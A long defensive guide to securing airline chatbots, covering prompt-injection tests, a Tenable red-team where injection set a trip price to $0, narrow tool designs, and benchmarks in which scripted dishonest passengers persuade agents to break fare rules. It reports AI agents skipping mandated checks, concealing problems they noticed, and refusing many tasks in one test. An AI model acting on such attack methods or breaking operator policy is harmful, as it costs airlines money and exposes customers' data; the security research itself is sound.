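The test of the repair used a version of AgentDojo that divides each suite's tools among several agents. In the travel suite, separate agents handle hotels, restaurants and rental cars, and a fourth handles flights, email and the calendar. Across all suites and five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. Every attack that got past the individually protected agents used boundary laundering. These were stock attacks, so 0.2% probably understates the success rate of an attacker who targets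 the messages between agents.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding refused tasks | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

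Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test, so its row covers only the other 45. With separate channels, task success fell by less than a quarter for each of the two strongest models, but by roughly two-thirds or more for each of the other three. An airline that runs a cheap model would find it hard to accept so many failed requests. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark the protection lowered its task success without making it more secure.

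Cutting off all communication between the agent that reads and the agent that acts prevents useful work as well as attacks. *Twin Agent* (2026) tested this separation on coding tasks with planted attacks. When nothing could pass from the reading agent to the acting agent, attack success fell from 97% to 0%, but task success also fell from 61.2% to 0%.

A shared credential can undo the split even if the agents never communicate. If the seat server and the refund server both log in to the reservation system with the same service account, the reservation system can't tell them apart and will accept a refund from either. The separation then depends on the seat server offering only seat changes. If a developer leaves a general-purpose function in each server, both agents can reach all six write tools, and the 12 paths in the two-agent design become (2 × 6) + (2 × 6) = 24 again. Each server therefore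 needs its own narrow permissions, enforced by the reservation system.

That argument is based on how access control works, because the experiments above tested messages between agents, not shared logins. In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) propose a stricter rule that covers both problems. Under this rule, an action may run only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to perform it. A hotel does not have permission to change a passenger's flight, so text from a hotel page could not contribute to a flight change, however many agents had handled it.

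Applied to complaints, the rule would block any refund influenced by a passenger's account of events, because passengers can't approve refunds. The airline would have to give passengers a narrower right, such as claiming an amount that the server calculates. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents unauthorised actions if the system correctly records every influence on the model, which is hard to do. They have so far run it only on AgentDojo tasks that read data, not on tasks that change anything.

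## Designing narrow tools for booking, check-in and complaints

In December 2025 the security firm Tenable published a test of an AI travel agent it had built in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making agents without writing code (*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 2025). The agent could create, fetch and edit a booking. Tenable filled the records with invented customers and card numbers, so no real data leaked.

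Tenable instructed its agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, SecurityBrief US reported. Nothing outside the model enforced this rule. Tenable also chose a function that fetches one record rather than many, expecting customers to see only one reservation at a time. But when a tester asked about several reservation numbers at once, the model called the function once for each number and returned several customers' card details.

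The edit function was meant for changes such as new dates or an extra guest, but it could write to every field in the record, including the price. Tenable used prompt injection to make the agent lower a price from $1,000 to $0.

### Missing checks on records and fields

The card leak happened because no server checked whose record the model was requesting, a check called object-level authorisation. Fetching one record per call limits how much a single call returns but not whose data it is. A cap on the number of calls would only have slowed the tester down.

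The free trip had a different cause. Customers may edit their own bookings, so checking only whether the customer had access to the booking would have let the price change through. The server also needed to check whether the customer was allowed to change each field. The security company Indusface gives an example from ordinary web software, where a user updates their own profile and the server accepts changes to fields they have no right to change.

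Field checks matter for reading as well as writing. A training exercise from Snyk, another security company, features a fictitious holiday-rental business whose booking details include staff notes and a payment token, and whose update function accepts a new total price. Tenable's agent had the same two faults, returning too much data and allowing price changes. A customer doesn't need to see a full card number in a chat, even when looking at their own trip, so the agent's fetch function should never have returned it.

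These flaws existed before chatbots, but a chatbot makes them easier to exploit because the attacker only has to describe the desired result and the model fills in the fields. On a website, the attacker has to work out which fields the server accepts and write a request by hand.

Tenable, which sells a product for monitoring AI systems, recommends limiting write access to particular fields or values, even if the operator has to split up its database. Its test shows that both checks can be missing despite an instruction to the model and a function with a reassuring name. Tenable designed the agent it attacked, so the test doesn't show how common such agents are.

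### A ticket without a payment

An airline can lose money on a correctly priced booking if the booking service doesn't verify the payment. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes a fictional travel agent called Varda, which connects to separate services for flights, payments and email. Varda's system prompt forbids it to confirm a booking without a successful payment. The booking service also requires a payment reference, but it accepts any reference in the right format without checking it against the payments database. An attacker who tricks the model into treating a payment as successful therefore gets a free ticket.

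To fix this, the booking service should look up the payment itself. Amit recommends that every service check its own inputs and treat whatever the model sends as untrusted. This protects the airline whether the model's error comes from an attack or an ordinary mistake.

Finding the reference in the database is only the minimum. If the service checked nothing else, a passenger who had paid $30 for a bag could use that reference to buy a $600 ticket. The service should also confirm that:

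- the payment succeeded and has not since been reversed;
- it covers the full price in the right currency;
- it belongs to this passenger and this order;
- it has not already paid for something else.

A simpler design removes the payment reference from the function. The server opens a payment for an order and marks the order as paid when the payment company confirms the payment. The model can then request the ticket without supplying a reference that could be wrong.

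Amit works for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, and he recommends such monitoring as a second layer of defence. An airline can add the payment lookup without buying anything.

### Excessive agency

Both agents share a weakness that OWASP calls excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damaging actions. The definition covers model errors as well as attacks.

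OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes:

- **Too much functionality.** The model has functions that its job doesn't require. A chatbot that reports the progress of refunds has this problem if its refund connection can also issue them.
- **Too many permissions.** The function does the right job but logs in to the system behind it with broader rights than it needs. A seat-change function has this problem if its login can also cancel flights.
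- **Too much autonomy.** The system carries out a high-impact action without anyone confirming it. Tenable's agent changed the price of a trip without asking any member of staff.

Fixing one cause can be enough to stop a particular attack. In OWASP's example, an assistant summarises a person's email using an add-on that can also send messages. An attacker sends the person an email that makes the assistant forward private information to the attacker. The developer could prevent this with an add-on that only reads mail, a login that only permits reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". An airline would be safer using more than one of these, because developers make mistakes in each.

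According to OWASP, logging and rate limits don't prevent excessive agency, but they reduce the damage and give staff time to notice it. For example, a limit of three refunds an hour is useful, but refunds within that limit may still be fraudulent.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's August 2026 list of the main risks to LLM applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking combines expert opinion with incident data. Prompt injection came first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer cases become public. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says that opinion and incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency.

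According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's separate list for AI agents recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. An airline can do this mostly by limiting which functions it writes for its chatbot.

### A read-only airline connector

Turkish Airlines lets customers connect its systems to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, through an MCP server with a narrow set of tools. Anthropic's *Turkish Airlines* lists eight tools for flight searches, flight status, city guides, promotions, booking details and baggage allowances. None of them books, changes, cancels or refunds anything, although the page advertises the connector as a way to "manage bookings". PromptArmor's *Turkish Airlines Connector Risk* lists the connector's only permission as "Read".

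The airline did this to limit the damage from an attack or a mistake in the developers' own code, according to *Building the First Airline MCP Server for Agent-Based Customer Interactions* (2026), the software company ZenML's summary of a talk about the project. Customers sign in through the airline's loyalty programme, and the server limits requests per member, mainly to stop others from copying flight availability in bulk. The server passes requests to the interfaces behind the airline's existing app and website instead of opening a new route into the core systems.

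These limits make booking somewhat less convenient, because customers receive a link with the flight details filled in and have to finish the booking elsewhere. ZenML reports that the airline is working on check-in through the assistant and considering rebooking after disruptions. Both require tools that write to the airline's systems.

### "Update booking" before and after

Suppose an airline wants its chatbot to move passengers to another flight. The quickest solution is a general "update booking" function that accepts a booking reference, the fields to change and their new values. The same function can also change seats, names, telephone numbers and anything else the airline later decides to include. A narrower function, "change to an offered flight", can only move the passenger to another flight.

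| | "Update booking" | "Change to an offered flight" |
|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | A booking reference, field names and new values | The number of an offer |
| What the function can alter | Any field, including the price and contact details | The flights in one booking |
| Who sets the price | The model | The server |
| How the server knows about payment | The model reports it | The server checks its own payment record |
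| Likely worst result if the model is misled | A free ticket, or a booking that the passenger no longer controls | A request that the passenger approve the wrong flight |

The narrow version works as follows:

1. The passenger asks for a later flight, and the model calls a search function. The server finds suitable flights, works out what each change would cost, and stores the results as numbered offers. Each offer belongs to this passenger's session and booking, and it expires after a few minutes.
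2. The passenger chooses a flight. The model calls "change to an offered flight" with the offer's number.
3. The server checks that the offer belongs to this session and has not expired. It also checks that the flight still has room and calculates the price again.
4. The server shows the passenger the flight and the amount on a screen outside the conversation.
5. After the passenger approves, the server collects the payment, changes the booking and tells the model whether the change succeeded.

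In a simple case, the server might calculate the price like this:

amount due = max(0, new fare − value of old fare) + change fee

If the new fare is $240, the old ticket is worth $180 and the fee is $30, the passenger owes $90. The model may repeat that figure in the chat, but it can't alter the amount the server charges. The server should also enforce the fare rules, which determine whether the fee applies.

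Step 3 repeats the calculation because fares can change. Booking.com tells developers in *About Booking.com MCP server* that prices and availability may change after a search. If the new fare rises to $260 before the passenger confirms, the amount due becomes $110 and the server has to ask for approval again. An airline could instead honour the first price for a few minutes, as long as the server used its own stored price, not one supplied by the model.

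Offer numbers don't have to be secret. A number copied from another passenger's chat fails the check in step 3 because it belongs to a different session.

The server should also carry out each approved change only once, because a model that receives no answer may repeat its call, which could charge the passenger twice.

Even with a narrow function, the model may overlook a cheaper flight or misread "Tuesday". A passenger can catch a wrong date on the confirmation screen, but won't notice a flight that the model never mentioned.

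### Booking tools

The tables in this part and the next two list twelve tools that an airline might give its chatbot. They are a worked example, not any airline's actual list, and the numbers are starting points. "Passenger's token" means a delegated token with the permission shown. Passengers give any required approval on a screen outside the chat.

| Tool | Model supplies | Permitted fields | Credential | Server checks first | Limits | Approval |
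|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List my bookings | Nothing | Reads flights, dates and travellers' names | Passenger's token: read | Passenger is signed in | 30 calls an hour | None |
| Find flights for a change | Booking, date, time of day | Reads flights and prices | Passenger's token: read | Passenger may change this booking | 20 searches an hour | None |
| Change to an offered flight | Offer number | Writes flights only | Passenger's token: change flights | Offer is valid; price is current; payment has arrived | 3 changes a day per booking | Passenger |
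| Hold a seat | Offer number | Creates a temporary hold | Passenger's token: create holds | Flight has room; passenger has no other hold | 15 minutes; 10% of each flight's seats | None |
| Cancel a booking | Booking | Writes booking status only | Passenger's token: cancel | Passenger may cancel for everyone in the booking; flight has not left | One booking per request | Passenger |

The first tool leaves out remarks, card details and passport numbers, so the model can't disclose them or follow instructions planted in a remark.

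Seat holds keep seats from paying customers, even though no money changes hands. Barracuda (2023) describes an OWASP example in which an attacker books 90% of an airline's seats, then cancels them all just before departure without paying a fee. The example doesn't involve a chatbot, but a chatbot that creates free holds on request would save the attacker some work.

A limit of one hold per passenger isn't enough if people can open many accounts. On an aircraft with 180 seats, 180 accounts could hold every seat and renew the holds every 15 minutes. If the airline capped holds at 10% of the flight's seats, the same accounts could hold at most 18. An attacker could still use up all the holds, but honest customers could buy a seat outright. To prevent the attack in OWASP's example, the airline would also have to limit free cancellations of full bookings.

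Cancellation and refunds are separate tools. If a misled model tries to cancel a trip and the passenger approves by mistake, staff may be able to restore the booking. That is harder once the money has been refunded, so the refund tool has its own checks and approval.

### Check-in tools

| Tool | Model supplies | Permitted fields | Credential | Server checks first | Limits | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
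| Choose a seat | Traveller, seat number | Writes seat only | Passenger's token: change seats | Seat is free; traveller may sit there; any fee is paid | 5 changes per flight | Passenger, if there is a fee |
| Open the travel-document form | Traveller | None; the form stores the details | Passenger's token: open forms | Traveller is in this booking | 5 forms a day | Passenger fills in the form |
| Open the dangerous-goods declaration | Traveller | None; the form stores the answer | Passenger's token: open forms | Check-in is open | 5 forms a day | Passenger answers |
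| Send a boarding pass | Traveller | Reads only "sent" or the reason for refusal | Passenger's token: request pass | Documents, declaration and security clearance are complete | 3 sends per flight | None; sent only to the app or the address on file |

The two form tools are deliberately limited. When a passenger needs to enter a passport number, the model can only open the form. The passenger types the number there, and the server sends the model a status showing whether the details are complete. The number never enters the text the model reads, so no planted instruction can make the model reveal it.

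A passenger may still type their passport number into the chat. The server can find and remove such numbers before the message reaches the model, although it will miss some formats. The form tool still helps because it gives the passenger an easy alternative.

The boarding-pass tool needs the strictest preconditions. For flights within, to, from or over the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks passengers' details against government watch lists. TSA then sends the airline a result that determines whether the airline may print a boarding pass, as described in the agency's *Secure Flight Program* (2008). Under the regulation, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, the airline must not issue the pass until it receives that result.

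Clearance also lapses when an airline sends TSA updated data about a passenger. All earlier results for that person become void, and the airline has to wait for a new one. Suppose a passenger is cleared in the morning and corrects the spelling of her name at noon. If the boarding-pass tool relies on a "cleared" mark from the morning, it will issue a pass that the rule forbids. The server should therefore look up the current result each time. The model must not be allowed to judge clearance from the conversation, which may still contain the earlier "you are ready to fly" message.

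Dangerous goods notices need a similar separation. US rules, as published on FindLaw, require airlines to show passengers which hazardous materials they may not carry, both when they buy a ticket and when they receive a boarding pass. The server should display the approved notice itself at both points, because a model's paraphrase might leave out lithium batteries or mention them only when asked.

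An older version of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), was more detailed about remote check-in, which should not finish until the passenger, "or a person acting on the passenger's behalf", had indicated that they understood the restrictions. The wording has since changed, but the form in the table follows the same idea. A person, such as a daughter checking in her father, has to answer it.

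The boarding-pass tool doesn't return the barcode to the model, since the barcode contains the booking reference.

### Complaint and refund tools

| Tool | Model supplies | Permitted fields | Credential | Server checks first | Limits | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a complaint | Flight, category, passenger's own words | Creates a case; can't write staff notes | Passenger's token: create cases | Passenger had a booking on that flight | One open case per flight | Passenger |
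| Request a refund | Ticket | Creates a request without an amount or account number | Passenger's token: request refunds | Ticket qualifies; no earlier refund; contact details not recently changed | One per ticket | Passenger; also staff above $300 |
| Issue a delay voucher | Case, reason from a fixed list | Creates one voucher | Voucher service's own account: issue vouchers only | Flight records support the reason; no earlier voucher for this flight | $50 each; 200 a day in total | None within the limits; otherwise staff |

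The complaint tool labels the passenger's words as the passenger's statement and stores them separately from staff notes. If a passenger includes a fake manager's approval in a complaint, it stays labelled as something the passenger wrote.

The refund tool has no field for the amount or the destination. The server calculates the amount from the ticket and returns the money to the original payment method. A persuasive passenger can make the model request a refund, but the server decides whether one is due. Refunds above the $300 threshold go to an employee, who should see the ticket and the server's calculation as well as the model's summary.

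The voucher tool is the only one of the twelve that doesn't run on the passenger's token, because that token carries only the passenger's rights and passengers can't issue vouchers. The voucher service needs its own account, which should be able to issue vouchers and do nothing else. The passenger's session still determines who receives the voucher.

The daily limit puts a ceiling on losses:

largest daily loss = $50 × 200 = $10,000

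That assumes every voucher is fraudulent and nobody notices before midnight. An airline that can't accept a $10,000 loss can lower either number. But a snowstorm may produce thousands of valid claims, and staff would then have to raise the limit by hand.

Per-passenger limits protect the airline only if new identities are hard to get. Barracuda describes another OWASP example, in which an attacker registers invented users with a ride-sharing app to collect referral credits. The voucher tool is less exposed to this attack because it requires a booking on a flight that the airline's records show as delayed. An attacker would have to buy a ticket for each voucher, and usually wouldn't know in advance which flights would run late.

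The fixed list of reasons for a voucher includes only claims that the server can check against the flight records. Those records don't show whether the crew was rude, so a person has to read complaints about rudeness.

### Raw access to the booking database

Some developers let the model write its own database queries instead of giving it individual tools. Through one connection, the model can then look up almost anything about bookings and, if the database account's permissions allow it, change or delete almost anything in them.

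Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) applied MATRA, a method for estimating the risks of a particular AI agent, to a hypothetical small online booking platform. The platform's only developer uses an assistant called OpenClaw, which can run commands on the live database and answer customers' emails. The platform is not an airline, and the risk scores come from expert judgement, not from attacks on a working system.

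The method rates likelihood and impact as low (1), moderate (2) or high (3), then multiplies them:

risk = likelihood × impact

For each scenario to occur, the model has to produce a wrong output and that output has to cause harm. The researchers rate how likely each step is by the easiest way it could happen, then use the lower rating as the scenario's likelihood. Blocking either step therefore lowers the risk.

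One of the researchers' scenarios involves no attacker. A developer asks the assistant to cancel unpaid bookings that are more than 90 days old. The assistant writes a valid command but omits the unpaid condition, so the database cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed purchases, and the revenue figures are wrong. The researchers rate the model's mistake as moderately likely and, if it occurs, highly likely to affect the database. They rate the impact as high, giving a risk score of 2 × 3 = 6.

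In another scenario, an instruction planted on a web page makes the assistant run an enormous query. The researchers' example pairs every booking with every other one, which for 100,000 bookings would produce 10 billion rows and could take the platform down for all its customers. In a third scenario, a customer emails hidden instructions to the support address, and the assistant replies with other customers' records.

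| Scenario | Risk by default | Control | Risk with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cancels paid bookings by mistake | 6 | Database account that can only read | 3 |
| Planted instruction overloads the database | 9 | Limits on query time, cost and connections | 3 |
| Customer's email extracts other people's records | 9 | Isolating the assistant's commands from the network | 9 |
| Same email | 9 | Approved email recipients only, and links cleaned of data | 3 |

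Isolation fails in the third scenario because the assistant's email and chat functions run outside the isolated part of the system, so data can still leave through them. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that a control has to be placed where the harm occurs. They still rate the chance of a successful injection as "high" throughout that scenario, because a support assistant can't avoid reading customers' emails.

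The scores are coarse, so the reasoning behind them is more useful than the numbers. A fall from 6 to 3 means three people familiar with the system might reasonably agree on "less likely", not that the risk has halved.

With the read-only account in the first scenario, however, the assistant can no longer cancel the unpaid bookings. The researchers suggest instead preparing the change and having a person confirm it before the database makes it permanent. A narrow tool could cancel the bookings with less risk. "Cancel overdue unpaid bookings" would accept only a number of days as input, and the server would always restrict the change to unpaid bookings. The tool could then show that the change affects 42 bookings and wait for approval. An employee who expected about 40 would approve that, but probably not a change affecting 4,200.

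A chatbot with read-only access can still disclose records. Pandya (2024), in *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot*, describes a client test for the security company Synack. The unnamed organisation's login page accepted any username, and its chatbot ran any database query he gave it, using a powerful account. He retrieved ten rows from a table of people as proof and found that he could also read files on the server. A read-only account would have prevented changes to the records but would still have let him read them.

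An airline has little reason to give a passenger chatbot raw database access, because passengers make fairly few kinds of request. Staff who analyse bookings have more reason to need it. They could query a separate copy of the data, so that neither a mistake nor a planted instruction affects live bookings. The copy could leave out names and contact details, and the airline could limit the size of queries.

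### What narrow tools cost

Twelve tools take more work than one general function. Each needs its own code, permissions, tests and limits, and someone has to update them when fares or check-in rules change. Airlines that fly to many countries will have more versions, since document rules differ by destination.

Turkish Airlines saved some of this work by reusing the interfaces behind its app, which already handled real customers. But an interface written for an app may rely on the app to send only sensible fields. If the app never sends a price, the airline may not have noticed that the server would accept one. An airline that reuses such an interface should test it with every field the server recognises, not only the ones on the app's screen.

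The larger drawback is probably that some requests fit no tool. A passenger may want to split a family booking after a bereavement, or keep a seat for a cello. A general function might manage either, but the twelve tools would send both to an employee. Microsoft puts the number of queries at Air India at about 40,000 a day. If narrow tools sent an extra 2% of that many queries to staff, the airline would have 800 more cases a day. At ten minutes each, they would take about 133 hours, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts. The 2% is a guess, and an airline could measure the real share in a trial before deciding.

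Some handovers to staff are worth keeping, because unusual requests are where a model is most likely to misunderstand and where a dishonest passenger has the most room to invent a story. Others happen only because a tool is missing. If hundreds of passengers a week ask to add a child's middle name, the airline can write a function for that with its own checks. Starting with narrow tools and adding more in response to actual requests is safer than starting with a broad "update booking" tool and trying to remove powers later, when other software may depend on them.

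Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app makers, recommends human approval for all high-impact operations. If passengers also have to confirm low-impact operations such as seat searches, they will learn to press "yes" without reading, and the refund screen will protect them less. Only three of the five booking tools run without approval, and none of those three spends money or changes a flight.

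Developers also need to remove tools they have replaced. OWASP gives the example of an add-on that developers tried out and replaced but left available to the model. An airline might similarly leave an early "update booking" function connected for years after introducing a narrower version. Even if no passenger used the old function, the model could still change any booking field through it.

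## Passengers who talk the chatbot out of the fare rules

Even with a narrow refund tool, if the airline lets the model decide who qualifies for a refund, a passenger can try to influence that decision by lying about the booking or by asking repeatedly until the model approves the refund.

A passenger can get a refund she isn't owed by lying about the facts, without trying to override the airline's instructions as an attacker does in prompt injection. Suppose the rules allow refunds for insured passengers, and a passenger without insurance says she has it. If the chatbot accepts her claim, it applies the right rule to a false fact. Content filters and delegated tokens don't help much, because the message looks honest and the booking is hers.

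### A simulated airline with written rules

Much of the research on this threat builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Sierra, which makes AI customer-service agents. The benchmark includes a fictional airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent under test has tools for reading the airline's database and six for changing it, including tools that cancel reservations and issue travel vouchers.

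A second LLM plays the passenger. It receives a short description of who it is and what it wants, and it never sees the agent's tool calls. The agent receives a written policy, which includes these rules:

- Passengers can't change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but they can pay to move to a higher cabin.
- Travel insurance costs $30 per passenger, and nobody can add it after booking.
- Anyone can cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers can always cancel, while everyone else needs insurance and a health or weather reason.

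The tools don't enforce the rules on flight changes and cancellations. The agent's policy includes a warning about this and requires the agent to make sure the rules apply before it calls the tool. An agent that accepts a passenger's false story can therefore cancel any ticket.

Written rules can also have gaps. Under this policy, a passenger with a non-refundable ticket could apparently upgrade to business class, cancel, and get the money back without lying, so only a better rule would prevent it.

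After each conversation, ordinary code compares the database with the one correct outcome. It also checks that the agent gave the passenger any required information, such as a price. This scoring misses some violations. For example, an agent can still pass if it makes the right change without first asking the passenger to confirm it.

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, and GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, completed 35.2% of them. In a separate comparison, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% when the researchers removed the airline policy, so it was using the policy, though not reliably.

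*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the airline setting and adds a telephone company whose simulated customers have their own tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. It also adds ways to score a conversation, including checks on which tools the agent called. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 56% of the airline tasks.

### Why a cooperative passenger is a weak test

An ordinary simulated passenger may ask for something forbidden, but it has no plan for getting it. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias" in simulated customers, which tend to be more cooperative than real ones. An agent may look safe in testing because the simulated passenger accepted its first refusal, while a real passenger with a $600 ticket at stake might keep arguing.

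Reviewers working with Barres and colleagues found that the simulated passenger made errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations, and in 13 of those an error made the task impossible. A benchmark score therefore reflects the passenger's errors as well as the agent's.

Even honest passengers can be much harder to serve than those in the standard simulation. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) searched for the most difficult behaviour that still fitted each simulated passenger's original goal, such as revealing information late. With these passengers, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 28.8% of airline tasks on a single try, down from 38.0%. Its estimated chance of completing a task in all four of four tries fell from 24.4% to 7.6%.

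### IBM's dishonest passengers

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, June 2025) tests agents with CRAFT, a group of LLMs that together play a passenger who has read the airline's policy and planned their lies. One LLM picks out the rules that block the passenger's request. Another invents a false premise under which the rules would allow it, and a third lists true facts the passenger should not mention, such as having a basic economy fare. The fourth talks to the agent and returns to the false premise when the agent refuses.

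The researchers also turned τ-bench into a security test called τ-break. They ran an agent without any policy on the 50 airline tasks, compared its actions with the correct ones, and checked by hand which of the extra actions broke a rule. This gave them 20 cases in which the passenger wants something forbidden. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action, not if it gets confused and does nothing.

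With GPT-4o as the agent, CRAFT succeeded in 56 of 80 runs (70.0%), and the ordinary simulated passenger succeeded in 34 of 80 (42.5%). Each set of 80 included four runs of every case.

A refused passenger can open a new chat, so the researchers also estimated the chance of at least one success in several tries:

success within k tries = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a passenger wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket and one of the four runs succeeds:

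- With one try, the chance is 1 − 3/4 = 25%.
- With two tries, there are six ways to choose two runs from four, and three of them miss the successful run. The chance is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.
- With four tries, the choice must include the successful run, so the chance is 100%.

CRAFT succeeded within four tries in 17 of the 20 cases (85.0%), compared with 12 (60.0%) for the ordinary passenger. If every run had an independent 70% chance of success, four tries would almost always be enough. The three cases where CRAFT failed were probably harder to attack than the others, so the type of request seems to matter as well as luck.

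Lies tailored to the fare rules worked better than general pressure. Appeals to sympathy succeeded in 50.0% of runs. Plain insistence and a fake notice that the airline had cancelled its policy, a form of prompt injection, each succeeded in 47.5%. Without the model that invents the false premise, CRAFT's success rate fell to 46.6%, barely above the ordinary passenger's rate.

The researchers tested a simpler rule in τ-bench's online shop. They told the agent to verify a customer's secret code before taking any sensitive action, and they built the verification tool to always report a failure, so the agent should never have gone ahead. GPT-4o went ahead anyway in 2.5% of runs, and at least once in four tries in 2 of the 30 cases (6.7%). Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 did so in 31.7% of runs and 46.7% of cases. The agents broke this clear rule much less often than the airline's fare rules,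 but they could still skip the check because the shop's other tools worked without it.

### Three defences in the prompt

Nakash and colleagues tried three defences that change only the text the model reads. The first ranks the policy above all other instructions and the customer's messages last. The second repeats the whole policy before each of the agent's replies. The third uses another model to select in advance the rules relevant to the customer's request, and repeats only those rules.

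The table shows CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o in the airline cases.

| Defence | One try | Within four tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Policy ranked first | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| Whole policy repeated | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Relevant rules repeated | 36.2% | 55.0% |

Repeating the relevant rules nearly halved the share of attacks that succeeded in one try against GPT-4o, but helped some other models much less. The researchers write that even with this defence, more than 80% of attacks succeeded within four tries, averaged over the five models they tested as agents. Their detailed results average 76%, with 90% for both Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3. By either average, a passenger willing to start a few new chats would usually succeed.

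The reminders probably don't work well enough because they repeat the rule without establishing whether the passenger's claims are true. A model that has already accepted a passenger's claim to have insurance can reread the insurance rule and still conclude that the refund is allowed. Ranking the policy first doesn't verify the claim either, and the researchers also found that models didn't consistently act on the ranking.

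The study had only 20 airline cases, so one case changes the four-try result by five percentage points. CRAFT had the complete policy, whereas a passenger can read an airline's published fare rules but is less likely to know what staff may offer as a goodwill gesture. Newer models have since replaced the ones that IBM tested.

### Tests on 2026 models

The closest repeat on 2026 models, *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is set in a simulated shop, not an airline. Its customers are persistent, can't see the shop's policy, and change tactics as the agent resists. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund issued as a new gift card and sent to an outside email address, without the approval that the policy requires.

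The table gives the share of conversations that the agent failed. In the last column, the customer began with an honest, unrelated request that the agent could fulfil.

| Model | Dishonest request alone | After an honest request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 64% |

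These rates aren't directly comparable with CRAFT's, because they include a second kind of failure. In many tasks, the customer eventually gives up and asks for something the policy allows, and an agent that refuses this request or handles it incorrectly also fails. The rates therefore overstate how often the customer persuaded the agent to break the policy, although the newer models can clearly still be persuaded.

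The friendly opening raised the failure rate for all six models, by 17 percentage points on average. This matters for airlines because a passenger can easily ask for a seat change before asking for an undeserved refund. Sending the policy again just before the dishonest request didn't help the two models tested this way, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their combined failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it.

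Google DeepMind's *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the τ²-bench airline itself, but with passengers who were mistaken, not dishonest. The passengers wrongly suggested that an upgrade or a cancellation would solve their problem, and backed down if the agent objected. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 86% to 64%, GPT-5.5's from 90% to 52%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 90% to 42%.

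The results show how easily a confident customer can steer an agent. The three Gemini models usually identified the problem in their internal reasoning, but in 23% to 34% of those conversations they never raised it with the passenger. A lower score here doesn't necessarily mean a security failure, though. A passenger who asks for an upgrade and pays for it hasn't cheated anyone, and some agents failed by handing the passenger to staff unnecessarily.

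Prompt instructions worked better in this test. Gemini 3.7 Flash's airline score dropped by 53% from its original level when the passenger kept insisting, but by 16% when the prompt also told the model to expect insistence and explain its reasoning. The model already had the facts, so it may have needed only encouragement to object. When a passenger lies, the model also has to find out that the claim is false.

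### Checking claims against the record

An airline should already have a record of whether a passenger bought insurance. In τ-bench, the reservation lists any insurance, and the agent has a tool for reading the reservation. An agent that grants the refund without checking is relying on the passenger's word alone.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a way to generate tests for this weakness. The simulated customer tries to trick the agent, and the database contains decoy entries, so only an agent that checks the customer's claims should take the right action.

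The table applies the same idea to claims that would matter under τ-bench's airline policy.

| Passenger's claim | Where to check it | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I bought insurance" | Booking record | Whether a sale failed to reach the record |
| "I booked this morning" | Time of booking | Nothing |
| "You cancelled my flight" | Flight status | Nothing, if the status is up to date |
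| "I'm a gold member" | Loyalty profile | Whether a recent upgrade is missing |
| "I'm too ill to fly" | No airline record | Whether it is true |
| "Your agent promised me a refund" | Staff notes and chat logs | Whether someone promised it by phone |

Small differences in a passenger's story can change the payment. Under the policy, eligible passengers who complain about a cancelled flight can receive $100 for each person in the booking. For a delay, they can receive $50 each, but only if they also change or cancel the trip. A family of four that describes a delay as a cancellation could therefore receive $400 instead of $200. The flight status shows whether the flight was cancelled or delayed, so the chatbot doesn't need to judge whether the family sounds honest.

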